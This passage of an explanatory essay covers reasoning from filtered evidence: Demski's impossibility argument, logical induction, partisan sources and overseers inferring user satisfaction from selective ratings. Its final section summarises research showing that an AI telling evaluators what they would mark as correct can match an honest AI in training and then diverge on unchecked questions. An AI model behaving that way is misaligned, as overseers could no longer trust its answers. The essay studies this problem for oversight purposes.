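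3. The listener believes that whatever the speaker claims is true, so it must also be at least 67% sure of $T$ itself.
4. If arithmetic disproves a sentence, the sentence's negation is a theorem and gets at least 67%. Minimal consistency then limits the sentence to 33%.
5. A program that computed these beliefs could therefore separate every theorem from every disprovable sentence, by checking which side of 50% each one falls on.

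No program can assign a probability above 50% to every theorem of arithmetic and 50% or less to every sentence that arithmetic can disprove. Suppose a program S could. We could then write a program D that reads the code of any program and runs S on the sentence "that program outputs 0 when it runs on its own code". D outputs 1 if S assigns the sentence a probability above 50%, and 0 otherwise. When D runs on its own code, the sentence is about D. If S assigns it a probability above 50%, D outputs 1, and arithmetic can disprove the sentence by following the run step by step. Otherwise, D outputs 0 and the sentence is a theorem. Both cases contradict the assumption about S.

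A test server could put an overseer in the same position. Suppose the server runs every possible program, a little at a time, and reports "pass" or "fail" whenever one finishes. The overseer can predict the next report by doing the same runs. But if the overseer is confident that the server works this way and reports accurately, it must already favour the correct result for every program that will finish, including those that will take a thousand years.

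### Which property could go?

Assuming perfect honesty is unrealistic, but relaxing the assumption slightly doesn't help. If the listener trusts every claim with probability $h$, it must give each theorem a probability of at least $h\times P(H)$. With $h$ at 90%, the argument still works once $P(H)$ passes 56%. It fails for every value of $P(H)$ only if $h$ is 50% or less. Letting trust vary from claim to claim is more useful. A listener can think a speaker is right 99% of the time and still be unsure about a claim that is too hard to check.

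The rich hypothesis space is also easy to give up, because real feedback channels are finite. A listener who considers only speakers that make at most a million statements avoids the impossibility proof, though the calculation may still take too long to finish. In the running example, each of 10,000 conversations could be satisfactory or not, and rated or not, so there are $4^{10{,}000}$ possible versions of the week, which is a number more than 6,000 digits long. The κ rule avoids considering each version by assuming that all satisfied users behave alike and that all dissatisfied users behave alike, so a few counts are enough to describe the week.

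Dropping minimal consistency isn't worth it, because it can guarantee a loss. A listener who assigns 60% probability to X and 60% to its negation would pay 60 cents for a bet on each that returns $1 if it wins, and would lose 20 cents overall whether or not X is true.

On the remaining issue, computability, one reply to Demski is that a theory of ideal rationality can ignore how long calculations take. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives two reasons to want more from a theory. In its first example, one option pays the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. The only guidance from standard theory is to calculate the digit. Since nobody can, taking the 0.6 seems sensible, and a theory of rationality should be able to explain why.

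In the second example, the first option is worth 1/2. The second is worth 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all the facts and always chose the best option would take the second option if it took the first, and the first if it took the second. No agent can do this, so the ideal here is contradictory as well as unattainable.

### Is the problem about filtering or about logic?

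In the comments on Demski's essay, one reader asked why the listener couldn't be confident in $H$ but mistaken about what the theorems are. The listener might think there is a 1% chance that the speaker ever claims $T$ and a 99% chance that the speaker claims its negation. Demski replied that $H$ is a specific program, which either lists $T$ or doesn't. If $H$ has more than a 50% chance, so does everything it implies.

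The reader then objected that the result had little to do with filtering, because the damage seemed to come from requiring the listener to already expect everything the speaker will ever say. Demski answered that Bayesian belief doesn't allow for consequences the listener hasn't worked out yet, and that each assumption is harmless by itself. Another participant suggested that if believing something means acting optimally on it, the listener can believe that the speaker is honest or believe the model of what the speaker will say, but not both. Demski eventually agreed that the essay was aimed at orthodox Bayesians, and that as research it would be better framed as a negative result about a particular way of assigning probabilities to mathematics.

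The objection seems right about the source of the difficulty. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows how ordinary probability has trouble even when there is no speaker. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

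But filtering can make the logical problem worse. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes an earlier result about a computable Bayesian that updates on mathematical statements. Someone who tells it only provable truths can push its beliefs up and down as often as they like by choosing their order. Updating on "X is provable" instead of X doesn't prevent this, but the mathematician Sam Eisenstat found a prior that does. This was the method Demski had in mind. The 2020 argument suggests that this prior can't easily be extended to learn about a rich range of speakers.

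### Learning whom to trust without modelling the report

Demski suggests that *logical induction* can handle filtered evidence without modelling how each report came about. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a market in which a share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Every day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence's shares, and that price is its probability that the sentence is true. A slow theorem prover settles more and more sentences as the days pass.

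A trader is a program that buys and sells at these prices. It exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A trader is efficient if its daily computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of days. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that such a sequence exists for any theorem prover.

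Its main illustration is the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs. Suppose Ramanujan's formulas are all true but take years to prove. If Hardy kept pricing new ones below 95 cents, a trader could buy them, wait for the proofs and make more than 5 cents each time. Hardy must therefore eventually price new formulas close to $1, long before anyone proves them.

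The same kind of learning could work for a speaker who selects evidence. In the example of the clever arguer who has time for only three signs, the correct chance of a diamond was 54%. An overseer who opened 200 such boxes would find diamonds in about 108 of them, and could use that rate for the next box without knowing how the arguer picks signs.

Demski's argument doesn't apply to a logical inductor, because the inductor's beliefs become fully consistent only in the limit. At any given time, it can be confident that a speaker lists every theorem and still assign a particular theorem a probability of 10%, which an orthodox Bayesian can't do.

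*Logical Induction* proves that an inductor's errors on a series of predictions average out to zero if it learns how each case turned out before predicting the next. Without that feedback, it can look badly calibrated for a very long time. In one example, statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the statements in each block are either all true or all false. A reasoner that can't predict the blocks should say 50% every time, but it may see a billion true statements in a row. Ratings could behave like this if thousands of them came from raters with the same misunderstanding. There is also no useful limit on how long learning takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to run in practice.

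### Two camps of partisan sources

A reply to Demski proposed a more practical case. Some news sources belong to one camp and some to another, and each camp wants to persuade us. Each camp has some reliable sources, but we don't know how many. Anyone persuaded by one camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable.

According to the reply, a rational reader can't work out what to believe, because updating a large network of connected beliefs is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Even a rough answer can be NP-hard to find, and a single observation can switch a reader from confidence in one side to confidence in the other. However, approximate updating is fast when no probability in the network is close to 0 or 1. One commenter pointed out that the argument needed a precise definition of the network and a proof that this particular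 network is hard to update.

A small version of the problem is easy to solve. Suppose two groups of raters disagree on 20 yes-or-no questions about a model. One group is right on 90% of them and the other on 10%, and the overseer thinks there's a 60% chance that group A is the better one. The disagreement is equally likely whichever group is better, so Bayes' rule leaves that chance at 60%. If the overseer then checks one question, chosen at random, and finds that A was right, the odds that A is better rise from 1.5 to 13.5, which is a probability of 93%. If B was right, A's chance falls to 14%, so this one answer is strong enough evidence that the overseer should change its mind about which group is better.

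Two stable answers appear if the overseer takes a common shortcut. It uses its current trust to guess which answers are right, then updates its trust according to how well each group matches those guesses. If it starts by treating A as right with probability $a$ and B as right with probability $1-a$, then wherever they disagree, it concludes that A is right with probability

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+(1-a)^2}.$$

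Starting from 60%, this gives 69%, and feeding each result back in gives 84%, 96% and 99.8%. Starting from 40%, the probability falls towards zero at the same rate. The overseer ends up almost certain without having learned anything new, because the shortcut, unlike Bayes' rule, counts the same disagreement again each time.

Two people who both follow Bayes' rule can still end up far apart if they start with different views of a source's reliability. In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson and Gebharter use a Bayesian model to show that this can happen even when people's views on the question don't affect how they treat the evidence. Suppose two overseers each think a claim is 50% likely to be true, and a source says it's true. One thinks the source is right 80% of the time and becomes 80% confident in the claim, while the other thinks it's right 40% of the time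 and becomes 40% confident. Both have updated correctly, and more unchecked statements from the source could drive them further apart.

The two-camp picture may also be too simple. In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, Joshi considers partisans who follow their side on many unrelated issues. They can be justified only if their side is reliable on all of them, which would make the other side systematically wrong on all of them. That is hard to explain when the issues are unrelated. An overseer should therefore allow for each camp being right about some topics, and check each topic separately.

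### Use simple models and check them

Some researchers are trying to model reports on a large scale anyway. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training an AI on records such as "author A wrote X", with "X is true" as one of several hidden facts that might explain the record, so the AI doesn't have to assume that the author is honest. Because exact Bayesian calculation is usually intractable, they add safety margins and have the system decline to answer when it is too uncertain. They also assume that nobody has adversarially selected the training data, so the design doesn't solve the problem of a motivated filter.

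A small team can use a more modest approach from Oesterheld and colleagues. Their bounded agent considers many simple hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and predicts its reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects to get, the agent has to keep testing it, and can reject it only if the rewards from those tests fall short of its predictions. For feedback, the hypotheses can be simple models of the filter that make predictions about cases the overseer will be able to check.

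Suppose the developer with 160 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down considers three values of κ equally likely: 1, 2.5 and 5. They predict that 44%, 67% and 80% of users were satisfied. The developer asks 50 randomly chosen users, and 39 say they were. That result is about four times as likely if κ is 5 as if it is 2.5, and more than 100,000 times as likely as if κ is 1. The developer can rule out a κ of 1 and keep the other two values. If only 10 of the 50 had been satisfied, all three predictions would have been far too high, and the developer would need a new model of the filter. The developer can do all this on a calculator, but the true filter may not be on the list. If a wrong choice would do serious harm, the developer can use worst-case bounds instead.

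Checking against outcomes works only for outcomes that someone can observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that answers questions about weather reports. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, but have no measurements of sunshine. An AI that reports its real beliefs and one that says whatever the evaluators would mark as correct can get the same scores in training, then give different answers about sunshine. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. A filter model has the same weakness. If the developer checks only its predictions of whether users were pleased, a model that predicts this perfectly may still be wrong about whether the advice was good.
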